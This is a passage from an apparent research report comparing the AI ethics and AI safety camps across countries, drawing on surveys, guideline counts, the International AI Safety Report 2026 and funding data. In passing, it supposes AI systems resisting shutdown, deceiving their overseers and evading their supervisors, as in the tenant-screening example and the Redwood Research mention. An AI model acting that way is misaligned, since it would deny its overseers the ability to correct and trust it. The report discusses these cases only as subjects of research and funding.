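These cases suggest that the safety groups recruit students and help them start careers, while ethics funders often support people and organisations that already have other work. A press-freedom group in Accra could carry on without its AI grant, but CeSIA or ILINA would have much more trouble surviving without donors who care about catastrophic risk.

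### When an organisation is an export

Most of these bodies are partly foreign and partly local. One of the clearest exports is a proposal for a Kenyan safety institute "modelled on the UK approach". It came out of an exchange in which Kenyan policymakers visited Britain in June 2024, according to the African Centre for Technology Studies' *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund*. British aid pays for the fund.

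| Body | Founders or leaders | Money or backing | Current agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA | Cecil Abungu | Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn | African policy, misuse, agents and liability |
| AI Safety Asia, 2024 | Co-founders include Lyantoniette Chua and Mungkol Sarin | AISTOF, for its 2026 summit work | Training officials, planning for AI crises |
| CeSIA, 2024 | A team from EffiSciences | AISTOF, Tallinn's fund, Longview and others | International red lines, EU rules, courses |
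| Deep Learning Indaba, 2017 | African researchers at home and abroad | Sponsors, including technology companies | Teaching machine learning |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, with partner institutions | Support from India's government | Testing AI in local languages and public services |

The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual meeting that began in Johannesburg. Its founders include Shakir Mohamed, lead author of *Decolonial AI*. Africans started it to address a need they had identified themselves, though foreign companies have helped pay for it. Volunteers run smaller versions in many countries. The Indaba belongs to neither camp, since its main purpose is to teach people to build AI.

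Aneja's network has used both camps' vocabulary from the start. Its launch session in New Delhi in February 2026 was billed as introducing a "Global South AI Safety Research Network", but the organisation's name refers to "trustworthy AI". In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Aneja says that the partners, who come from India, Africa and Brazil, want to do "field building within the Global South". Their first five projects cover multilingual tests, harms to women, public procurement, methods for evaluating AI's effects on work, and health information.

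At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a fault the tests might catch. When a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken, her words may translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and the system could miss an emergency. Safety and ethics researchers would both want to fix that fault. The network's first projects do not include work on catastrophic misuse or machines that escape control.

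The network seems to set its own agenda. It will also publish a Global South AI Safety Report, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate, another founder of the Indaba. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) records that within about a month Aneja gave a speech on social justice in Berlin and attended a meeting of AI safety scientists in Singapore. She can attend the safety camp's meetings and use its term "safety" without adopting its priorities.

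### Whether the quarrel reached France

France has both an active safety group and a much older rights movement, so it is a good place to look for conflict between the two. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the safety group, CeSIA, advised the organisers and held round tables with officials and companies such as Mistral. Also before the summit, more than twenty organisations, including rights and environmental groups, formed a coalition called Hiatus to oppose the rapid spread of AI that the summit was promoting. The rights movement did not come from the United States, since one Hiatus member, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, has existed since 1898.

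The coalition's manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), condemns labour exploitation, discrimination, environmental damage and the use of AI to cut public services. It blames technology companies, the military and governments. It does not mention extinction or safety groups. The coalition made the same case in an opinion article, Le Monde's *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), which no safety group appears to have signed.

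Other French critics come closer to the American complaint. La Vie des idées (2025), an academic magazine, calls superintelligence a "mythology" and traces it from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil to the pause letter of 2023. Pajot (2024), writing for the foreign-policy institute Ifri, discusses how certain narratives draw regulators' attention to long-term risks. Amnesty International France's *Sommet mondial pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025) calls the risks it lists "proven", perhaps to distinguish them from speculative ones, though the list includes autonomous weapons.

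In a 2024 fundraising appeal, CeSIA wrote that AI ethics and AI safety were somewhat divided and that "sparks" of this division had appeared in France. It gave no examples, and it promised to invite people with different beliefs to its discussions.

Two years later, CeSIA was defending some of the ethics camp's causes. Its *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* criticised the Digital Omnibus for delaying the EU's rules on high-risk systems. It also reported a poll in which 62 percent of respondents chose "safety, rights and ethics", offered as a single priority, over performance and innovation. We can't tell from this wording whether respondents cared more about safety or ethics, but it shows that CeSIA wants to present the two together.

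CeSIA and the members of Hiatus still seem to work separately, without joint statements or shared staff. They also disagree about strategy. CeSIA helps the Commission apply the AI Act, while Hiatus thinks the Act mainly promotes a growing market and wants drastic restrictions on the use of AI. This disagreement could become a quarrel between reformers and opponents of the technology, but neither group appears to have attacked the other by name. Broi (2026), in *Effective Altruism*, suggests this is partly because the movement is still little known and the controversy about it is strongest in the United States.

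People from the two camps mix more in southern Africa. The Global Center on AI Governance, which has worked with the Gates Foundation and the digital-rights funder Luminate, helped found Aneja's network. It is also a partner in a safety hub at the University of Cape Town that the British and Canadian governments fund, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. The field there may be too small for each camp to have its own institutions.

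### Imported priorities

Critics could reasonably say that these groups teach Africans and Asians to share Californians' worries. The charge is plausible because the money gives talented graduates a reason to take an interest in existential risk, whatever they thought was important before. A Kenyan data labeller on Sama's top rate of $2 an hour would need about three years of full-time work to earn ILINA's $12,000 stipend.

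At a roundtable that ILINA and AI Safety South Africa organised in New Delhi in February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said Africans had to redefine existential risk. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) quotes him as responding "come on" to the chance of "an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa". He considered threats to democracy and social harmony much more likely. He also warned that systems built without African knowledge and culture could cause something like the extinction of a civilisation.

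Thigo still called research on rogue models important work for a few scientists. His nuclear example makes loss of control sound more remote than it is, since a model that resists shutdown could damage a bank or a power grid without access to weapons. But he was a guest, not a member, so his speech shows that ILINA was willing to hear objections but doesn't show that its fellows share them. The revised research agenda is better evidence that members can adapt what they receive.

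Local chapters of Encode, an American youth organisation, have done something similar. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, calls for safety institutes in the Global South and a moratorium on autonomous weapons and, in the same list, for human-rights assessments and action against bias in language and culture.

The charge applies to the ethics camp too. Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian-American researcher on Thigo's panel, said that much American work on bias starts from race and so misses caste, tribe and religion. Southern rights groups also have foreign donors, but they direct most of their criticism at companies. In July 2026 two networks, with 45 and 26 member organisations, accused "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" of dominating AI, as reported in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue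 a joint statement* (2026). The African digital-rights group CIPESA has published a demand for public computing centres that researchers in poorer countries could use. Safety researchers in Nairobi or Lagos would have good reason to support it, since they also need computing power to test models.

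## What surveys, guidelines and research literatures show across countries

The people who run groups such as CeSIA and ILINA chose to work on AI, so their views may be unusual in their own countries. Surveys, counts of ethical guidelines and large research reports cover many more people and documents. They could show whether people who worry a lot about discrimination tend to worry little about catastrophe, and the reverse, and whether documents divide the same way. Most of the surveys can't show this, because pollsters usually publish national averages, which don't show whether the same people hold both worries.

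### Averages and clusters

The table describes two invented countries with 100 people each.

| Worried about (invented figures) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Both discrimination and extinction | 40 | 10 |
| Discrimination only | 10 | 40 |
| Extinction only | 10 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| **All who worry about discrimination** | **50** | **50** |
| **All who worry about extinction** | **50** | **50** |

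Suppose polls of 100 people in each of two countries find that 50 worry about discrimination by AI and 50 worry about extinction. In country A, 40 of the 50 people who worry about discrimination also worry about extinction, while in country B only 10 do. The correlation between the two worries, which can run from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always together), is 0.6 in country A and −0.6 in country B. Only country B has anything like two camps, even though the poll totals are the same in both countries.

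Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because Greeks might worry more than Finns about both discrimination and extinction even if different people held each worry.

Country averages also miss most of the differences in opinion. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to questions about losing jobs to machines, riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. Some of the variation within countries is probably noise, since people answer single questions a little carelessly, but it is large enough that there could be clusters of opinion that national averages don't show.

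### What the international polls asked

Several organisations have polled people in dozens of countries about AI. The polling company Ipsos covered 32 countries in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*. The Pew Research Center, an American institute, covered 25 in its previous survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), and 37 in its latest, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Gallup also covered 37 in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026).

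| Survey | Countries | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both | "Equally both" was the largest group in 15 countries |
| Pew, 2026 | 37 | Whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs | More people expected losses than growth |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 | Positive or negative feelings about AI | More adults were positive in 34 countries |
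| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 | Excited or nervous about AI | Nearly equal numbers for each |
| Bautista and colleagues, 2026 | 29 | Worry about jobs, and comfort with driverless cars and robot surgery | About 60 percent worried about jobs |

Gallup and Pew Research Center got different results on how people feel about AI, probably more because of their wording than because they polled different countries. Positive feelings were ahead in all but three of Gallup's countries, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. A year earlier, Pew had found no country where the largest group was more excited than concerned, but it offered a middle answer, which a median of 42 percent of people chose. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found the same thing. In Pew's recent American survey,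 37 percent chose the middle answer, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

The polls are more consistent about where people worry. Gallup reported high levels of worry in Western countries. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71 percent expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But region is only a rough guide, since Japanese and South Korean adults are unusually comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery, while Filipinos expressed the most concern on all three questions Bautista and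 colleagues studied.

None of these headline questions separates the ethics camp's worries from the safety camp's. People in either camp could worry about jobs: a trade unionist might expect employers to use today's software to cut staff, and a believer in superintelligence might expect machines to do all work within a decade. At most, the polls show that people in some countries are more worried than those in others, which is closer to the division between caution and adoption in African and Latin American policy.

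Ipsos reports that many of the people who say AI makes them excited also say it makes them nervous, an overlap that could not be learned from the totals. If such different feelings often occur together, two worries might too.

### Students at two Beijing universities

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University asked Chinese students more directly about the two sets of concerns. They surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua, and published the results in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. They recruited the students through online message boards open only to members of each university, and paid them a few yuan each.

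Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. About 17 percent agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 64 percent disagreed. When an American pollster asked a similar question, 44 percent of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. However, the answer options differed, because the students could agree or disagree while the Americans had to judge how likely extinction was.

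The students also ranked seven risks of AI. Surveillance received the most first places, with 27 percent, followed by existential risk and then misinformation. When the researchers combined the full rankings, surveillance stayed first, but misinformation moved ahead of existential risk. Bias by race, age or sex came second from last on both counts, above harm to AI systems themselves. Existential risk, the safety camp's main concern, therefore ranked well above bias, the ethics camp's oldest subject, but overall it came behind surveillance and misinformation, which also concern the ethics camp. The number of students in Beijing who named surveillance is notable because Chinese researchers have to be careful on that subject.

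A ranking can't show whether the same student worried about both surveillance and extinction, because moving one risk up pushes another down. If everyone ranked seven risks at random, any two would have a correlation of about −0.17, even though nobody had an opinion on them. Ratings avoid this problem because a student can give both risks ten out of ten.

These students attend the two most selective universities in the country, so their answers may not reflect the views of the wider Chinese public. The survey was in Chinese, and some terms had to be replaced, such as "transformative AI", which became the more familiar Chinese phrase for frontier AI.

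### Whether one worry goes with another

Few studies outside English-speaking countries seem to report how worry about present harm correlates with worry about catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from a short psychological questionnaire with a three-item "fear of AI" scale. People rate how much they agree that they fear AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that AI will cause many job losses.

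Psychologists check such a scale with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. For three items that vary about equally,

α = 3r / (1 + 2r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a study of about 1,050 people that seems to have used the German version, reports an alpha of 0.77 for the fear scale. That gives an average correlation of about 0.53. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, the alpha was 0.66 and the average correlation about 0.39.

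The three correlations in the first study average 0.53, so none of them can be negative, and people who expected AI to destroy humankind also tended to expect job losses. With an average of 0.39, a slightly negative correlation is possible but unlikely.

This counts against opposed clusters among the public, at least where the German version was used. But job losses are a poor substitute for discrimination or surveillance, and someone who dislikes AI may agree with every negative statement about it without having thought about any of them. A better study would ask people in countries such as Brazil or South Korea to rate biased hiring software and uncontrollable AI separately, and would control for their general attitude to technology.

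### Experiments on distraction

The experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, cited earlier as evidence against the distraction complaint, tested whether raising one worry about AI lowers the other. Both researchers work in Zurich, but their participants were 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited online for three studies between February and June 2024.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,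 how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on immediate harms were less tidy:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
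| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the effects that a researcher testing 69 hypotheses will find by luck. The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second study, and it did not reappear in the third. Based on the published figures, the third study's margin of error on that rating was roughly 0.3 points either way, so headlines about extinction could still reduce the rating by up to about 0.2 points, though a much larger effect is unlikely.

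Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups survey answers that tend to rise and fall together. Existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, which means that answers about one kind of risk are more closely related to each other than to answers about the other kind. This does not show that respondents fall into two clusters. People who worry more about one kind of risk may also worry more about the other, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though height and weight are distinct. The correlation between the groups would show whether the two worries are opposed, and it could be calculated from the data that Hoes and Gilardi have made public.

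Their results therefore suggest that the American and British publics do not treat the two concerns as competing, even though American and British experts often have. The results are not evidence about people who read the news in other languages, such as Hindi or Portuguese. An undivided public in Brazil would also be weak evidence that Brazil lacks the two camps, since the United States seems to have both an undivided public and a divided field.

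### How an undivided public can supply two camps

A purely statistical effect could produce part of that difference. Suppose that worrying about discrimination and worrying about extinction are unrelated in some country, and that of every 100 people, 25 worry about both, 25 only about discrimination, 25 only about extinction and 25 about neither. People with neither worry are unlikely to take up work on the dangers of AI. If none of them do, the correlation between the two worries among the remaining 75 is −0.5, because anyone who doesn't have one worry must have the other.

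*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which reports a German-funded survey of 1,100 members of the public and 119 AI experts, describes this kind of selection bias in a footnote. The same effect would occur in Seoul, Nairobi or London. It would make researchers specialise without making them dislike each other, so a negative correlation among experts would not prove rivalry. A survey of experts would also have to include people who work on neither subject, because leaving them out would itself produce part of the negative correlation.

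### Counts of ethical guidelines

If the division exists in documents, texts that cover one set of concerns should tend to omit the other. The best-known early count, by Anna Jobin and colleagues in 2019, covered 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency appeared in 86 percent of them, justice in 81 percent, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 71 percent each, and privacy in 56 percent. Like national averages, these percentages don't show which concerns occur together.

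*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that in another early count, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, fairness appeared in all 36 documents, safety or security in 81 percent and human control of technology in 69 percent. Every document that covered safety or human control therefore also covered fairness, so the documents did not split into separate fairness and safety clusters. However, "safety" in such texts often means ordinary reliability, and "human control" often means a right to have a person review a decision, as it did in the EU's 2019 guidelines.

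Corrêa and colleagues, most of them at a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, then made a larger count. They collected 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted them by the problems that motivated them. Forty-seven percent dealt only with short-term problems such as discrimination and privacy, 52 percent covered both short-term and long-term problems, and 2 percent dealt only with long-term problems such as superintelligence or extinction. Academic institutions produced 66 percent of the long-term-only documents and non-profit organisations 33 percent, which fits a total of three documents.

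The 52 percent is weak evidence that guidelines address both camps' concerns, because the combined category was broad. The researchers put a document in it if it dealt with current problems and also with effects such as lost jobs, environmental damage, autonomous weapons, interference in elections or existential risk. A guideline on fair hiring that also discussed unemployment in 2040 could have counted as covering both without mentioning catastrophe. In an earlier review of 21 guidelines, Thilo Hagendorff complained that they neglected existential risk. He also found too little on labour rights and disinformation, which are concerns of the ethics camp.

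Corrêa and colleagues' search also favoured the ethics camp. They started from two existing collections, one an inventory of "AI ethics guidelines", and then looked for more. Of the eight search phrases they list, four contain "ethics" and none contains "safety". Such a search will find few texts by people who avoid the word "ethics".

Language also limited the sample. The team could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so a Chinese or Korean document could be included only in translation. Of the 200 documents, 82 came from the United States and Britain, 11 from China, eight from Japan, one from India and one from the whole of Africa. The researchers acknowledge this bias and note that 17 African states had privacy and data protection laws that their search for guidelines missed.

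Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT and before AI companies began to publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Few of these frameworks have any trigger for discrimination, so a new worldwide count that included them would probably contain many more documents about catastrophe alone. Iluobe and Selvan's newer collection of African strategies can't be used to check this, because they scored ethics and safety together.

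### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises for governments the research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The report is a good test of that argument.

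On a first look, the complaint is justified. The 2026 edition's chapter on risks runs to about 51 pages, in eight sections:

- **Malicious use (26 pages):** criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions (13 pages):** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks (12 pages):** effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

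Loss of control has eight pages, more than any other section, while the contents page has no heading for bias, privacy or environmental damage. A section on unreliable systems could still discuss biased results, and the ethics camp would recognise several of the other subjects, such as sexual images made without consent and people losing work to software.

The omission was recent and deliberate. Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. They narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, to complement other assessments that cover human rights and fairness, including one by a UN scientific panel. The complaint is therefore wrong about the 2025 edition but largely right about the headings of the 2026 one.

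The decision turned one document that covered both sets of concerns into a narrower one that relies on other assessments to cover the rest. If ministers read both Bengio's report and the UN panel's work, each group of experts can concentrate on what it knows. If they read only Bengio's, perhaps because he is famous, discrimination will get less attention than it did in 2025. The decision created a new division by topic, but the people who made it gave no sign of thinking research on bias a waste of money.

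People from both camps worked on the text, although its headings mostly suit one of them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studied how rarely the two camps engage with each other, belonged to the writing group. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have warned of extinction, and Alondra Nelson, who oversaw the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The organisations that reviewed drafts included AI Safety Asia, Urvashi Aneja's Digital Futures Lab and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which belongs to the ethics camp.

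The writers were much less mixed by country. Of the 33 other than Bengio, about two thirds gave an affiliation in the United States or Britain. Most of the rest worked in continental Europe or Canada. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was the only one at an organisation in Asia, and none listed an institution in Africa or Latin America. A British government institute and a Canadian research institute provided the secretariat. The report is in English, and its writers could easily miss research published only in Chinese or Portuguese.

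Governments elsewhere took part through an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and organisations, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword in which he tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, a broader idea of safety than the contents page suggests. The panel could give only technical feedback, and the writers, who worked mostly in the United States, Britain and other rich countries, had full discretion over the text. A Nigerian panel member could therefore ask for the pages on bias to be restored but could not require it.

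## Whether funding, media and universities caused the Anglophone split

The structural explanation could account for why American and British experts are divided when the public doesn't seem to be. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. Rivalry between the camps is stronger in the United States and Britain than elsewhere.
2. Those two countries have separate funders for each camp, a combative press and separate academic venues, and other countries don't.
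3. When these structures arrive somewhere new, rivalry follows.
4. No other difference between countries explains the pattern as well.

The evidence of stronger rivalry is good for the United States, since the organisations behind the pause letter, the extinction statement and DAIR's reply were all American. It is weaker for Britain, where more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained to the prime minister before the Bletchley summit that his agenda left out workers and communities AI was already affecting.

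In most other countries, the sharpest disputes have set rights groups against governments and companies. Continental Europe is a partial exception because of the fight over superintelligence in the EU's expert group and the later attack from Karlsruhe on "wishful worries". The comparison also slightly understates the division elsewhere, because a researcher in São Paulo who wants to criticise a Californian institute will probably do it in English on an American platform, where it looks like part of an American dispute.

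### American money for safety

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

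Individual grants have become very large. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

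The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based partly on guesses, lists four other sizeable donors for 2025: Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Schmidt Sciences. Together they gave about $135 million. They aren't all Anglophone, since Macroscopic is Swiss and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from the Estonian Jaan Tallinn.

The recipients are more concentrated than the donors. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants from around early 2025, doesn't give countries, but most of the names can easily be matched to one. American and British recipients, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Oxford, got more than four fifths of the $27.9 million in the 24 grants with stated amounts. An Australian policy group got $580,236. ML4Good, the course that spread from France to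 Brazil, got $140,382, or half a percent. These grants are a small sample of the organisation's giving, so the shares across all its grants could be somewhat different.

### American money for ethics and public-interest work

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The five funding areas are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The foundations mention driverless cars and automated lending under security. They don't mention loss of control over AI in any of the five descriptions.

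The coalition's first pooled grants went largely to the ethics camp's best-known institutions. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, among others, and $3 million for a project that Data & Society leads. The 12 recipients shared $8 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution. The foundations also make their own grants, such as the additional $10 million MacArthur announced in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

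This money is more focused on the United States than the coalition's name suggests. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community projects, but only nonprofits based in the United States could apply. Some of the coalition's money still reaches other countries indirectly, because DAIR has fellows abroad and another grantee, the Pulitzer Center, supports journalists around the world.

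The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gives more widely. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) counts more than $75 million in 149 grants across 13 countries. But the foundation's recipients include a service that advises farmers and a charity that forecasts medical needs after disasters. They use AI to provide services, which isn't the main work of either camp.

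### European foundations and public research

European donors came to AI differently. For the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), researchers interviewed 11 foundations and looked up 32 more. Few of these foundations named AI in their strategies. Most described their subject as democracy and became interested in technology when it began to affect democracy. The review traces the focus on democracy partly to Europe's experience of Nazism and war.

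The European AI & Society Fund pools foundations' money for civil-society groups. The fund reports that it has awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020 (*18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*), including €3.5 million in 2024 (*Our impact in 2024*). More than half of the 60 organisations it supported in 2025 worked on social and environmental justice (*Annual report 2025*).

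Part of this money is American. The King Baudouin Foundation lists Ford, Mozilla and the Open Society Foundations among the early backers, and the Hewlett Foundation and a group linked to the Omidyars have joined since. So American funders have supported AI ethics work in Europe for six years, and some European safety groups have received money from American safety funders too. The fund's account of its grantees' achievements covers discrimination, face recognition, data centres and chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. The grantees' opponents were companies and governments. In France, where both ethics and safety groups are active, neither side appears to have attacked the other by name.

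This counts against the premise that rivalry follows the structures, though a rivalry could still develop. CeSIA, the French safety group, began only in 2024, and the American camps had about eight years of funding before their quarrel. Language may also hide some of the evidence. Grantees in Spain and Poland told the European fund that foundations were slow to recognise them because most of their work was in local languages. The European groups best known abroad may therefore be the ones that already fit American donors' expectations.

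Public research funding differs in that one programme often covers several disciplines. The EU and the British and Swiss governments are spending about €10 million on ELSA, a network of 26 research institutions and companies, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022). ELSA's researchers have to combine technical robustness with legal and ethical principles, as the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* explains. One of their three main problems is how to keep human oversight of automated decisions meaningful.

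Engineers and lawyers in a network like ELSA have to plan their work together, which makes them less likely to split into separate groups. But ELSA's test cases include health, driving and document processing, and "safe" mostly means reliable and hard to attack, so the network connects ethics with ordinary engineering more than it connects the AI ethics and AI safety camps. Britain also pays for part of ELSA, so this kind of research exists even where the two camps are divided.

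### Comparing the totals

| Source of money | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | AI safety, security and field-building |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | More than $1 billion | The same |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025, pledged | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |
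| European AI & Society Fund | 2024 | €3.5 million | Civil-society work on AI |
| European AI & Society Fund | Since 2020 | €13.6 million | The same |
| ELSA | Whole project, announced in 2022 | €10 million | Research on secure and safe AI |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year over five years. Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that amount in 2025 and expects to commit about ten times that amount in 2026. In 2024 it committed more than 40 times as much as the European fund awarded.

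These ratios exaggerate the difference between the camps. Technical safety research needs costly computing, and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for more of it and to pay higher salaries. Two thirds of the European fund's grantees also got money directly from its partner foundations. The table omits university salaries, which support many ethics researchers. But Humanity AI's pledge includes grants for schools and the arts that few people would call AI ethics. Even with generous allowances for all this, private donors now give far more to safety than to ethics.

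A gap this large doesn't show that safety takes money from ethics, though it makes resentment understandable. The two camps mostly depend on different donors. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that his colleagues took up AI when the subject seemed weird, because they saw a low probability of an enormous outcome. If donors who reason like that hadn't funded AI safety, they would probably have spent the money on pandemic prevention or farm animal welfare rather than audits of hiring software.

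Separate donors therefore explain why the two groups are separate better than they explain the rivalry. Groups that apply to the same ministry have a reason to disparage each other, while groups with their own donors have less reason to fight but also little reason to meet. Donors' rules can also keep them apart. A Coefficient Giving call on AI governance, reproduced on the grants website Granted AI, excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks". Suppose a team wanted to study a tenant-screening AI agent for both bias against applicants and attempts to evade its supervisors. The team would probably have to write separate proposals to two donors, and might well end up with two papers at two conferences.

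The argument that money made the quarrel bitter is stronger. The European review, published in June 2023 in the middle of the public quarrel, cites a manager at the MacArthur Foundation who said that American funding for work against biased AI had grown after the racial-justice protests of 2020 but was already receding. Ethics researchers were complaining about lost attention just as their funding had stopped growing, while new organisations with wealthy donors were getting the headlines. That could have caused resentment even if no funder moved money from one camp to the other.

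The link between safety funding and AI companies could widen the split. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger denied that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If much of that goes to safety, it will give some circumstantial support to the ethics camp's charge that talk of catastrophe serves the companies, whatever the grantees do with the money.

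### Whether the money came first

The dates suggest that the funders backed founders who already disagreed, then paid for much of the growth that followed. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. By then Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made their main arguments, and the Future of Life Institute was a year old. Berger writes in the same letter that the first problem was a shortage of people to fund.

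The training programme MATS shows how this worked. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with an existential-risk group at Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave the project $250,000, and the first full cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. The students were already concerned about the risks before the grant, but without it they might have found other jobs, and many of the later fellows might never have entered the field. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so it doesn't have to persuade people to join. Some presumably apply because the field now offers careers.

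Berger told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in thinking so, but the claim is plausible, since few companies or universities would have paid for such work in 2015.

The ethics camp's history is similar. American foundations first funded work on AI and society on a large scale around 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru were already doing the kind of research they would support. Gebru fell out with Google over her own research before foundations funded her institute, DAIR, so that funding did not cause the disagreement.

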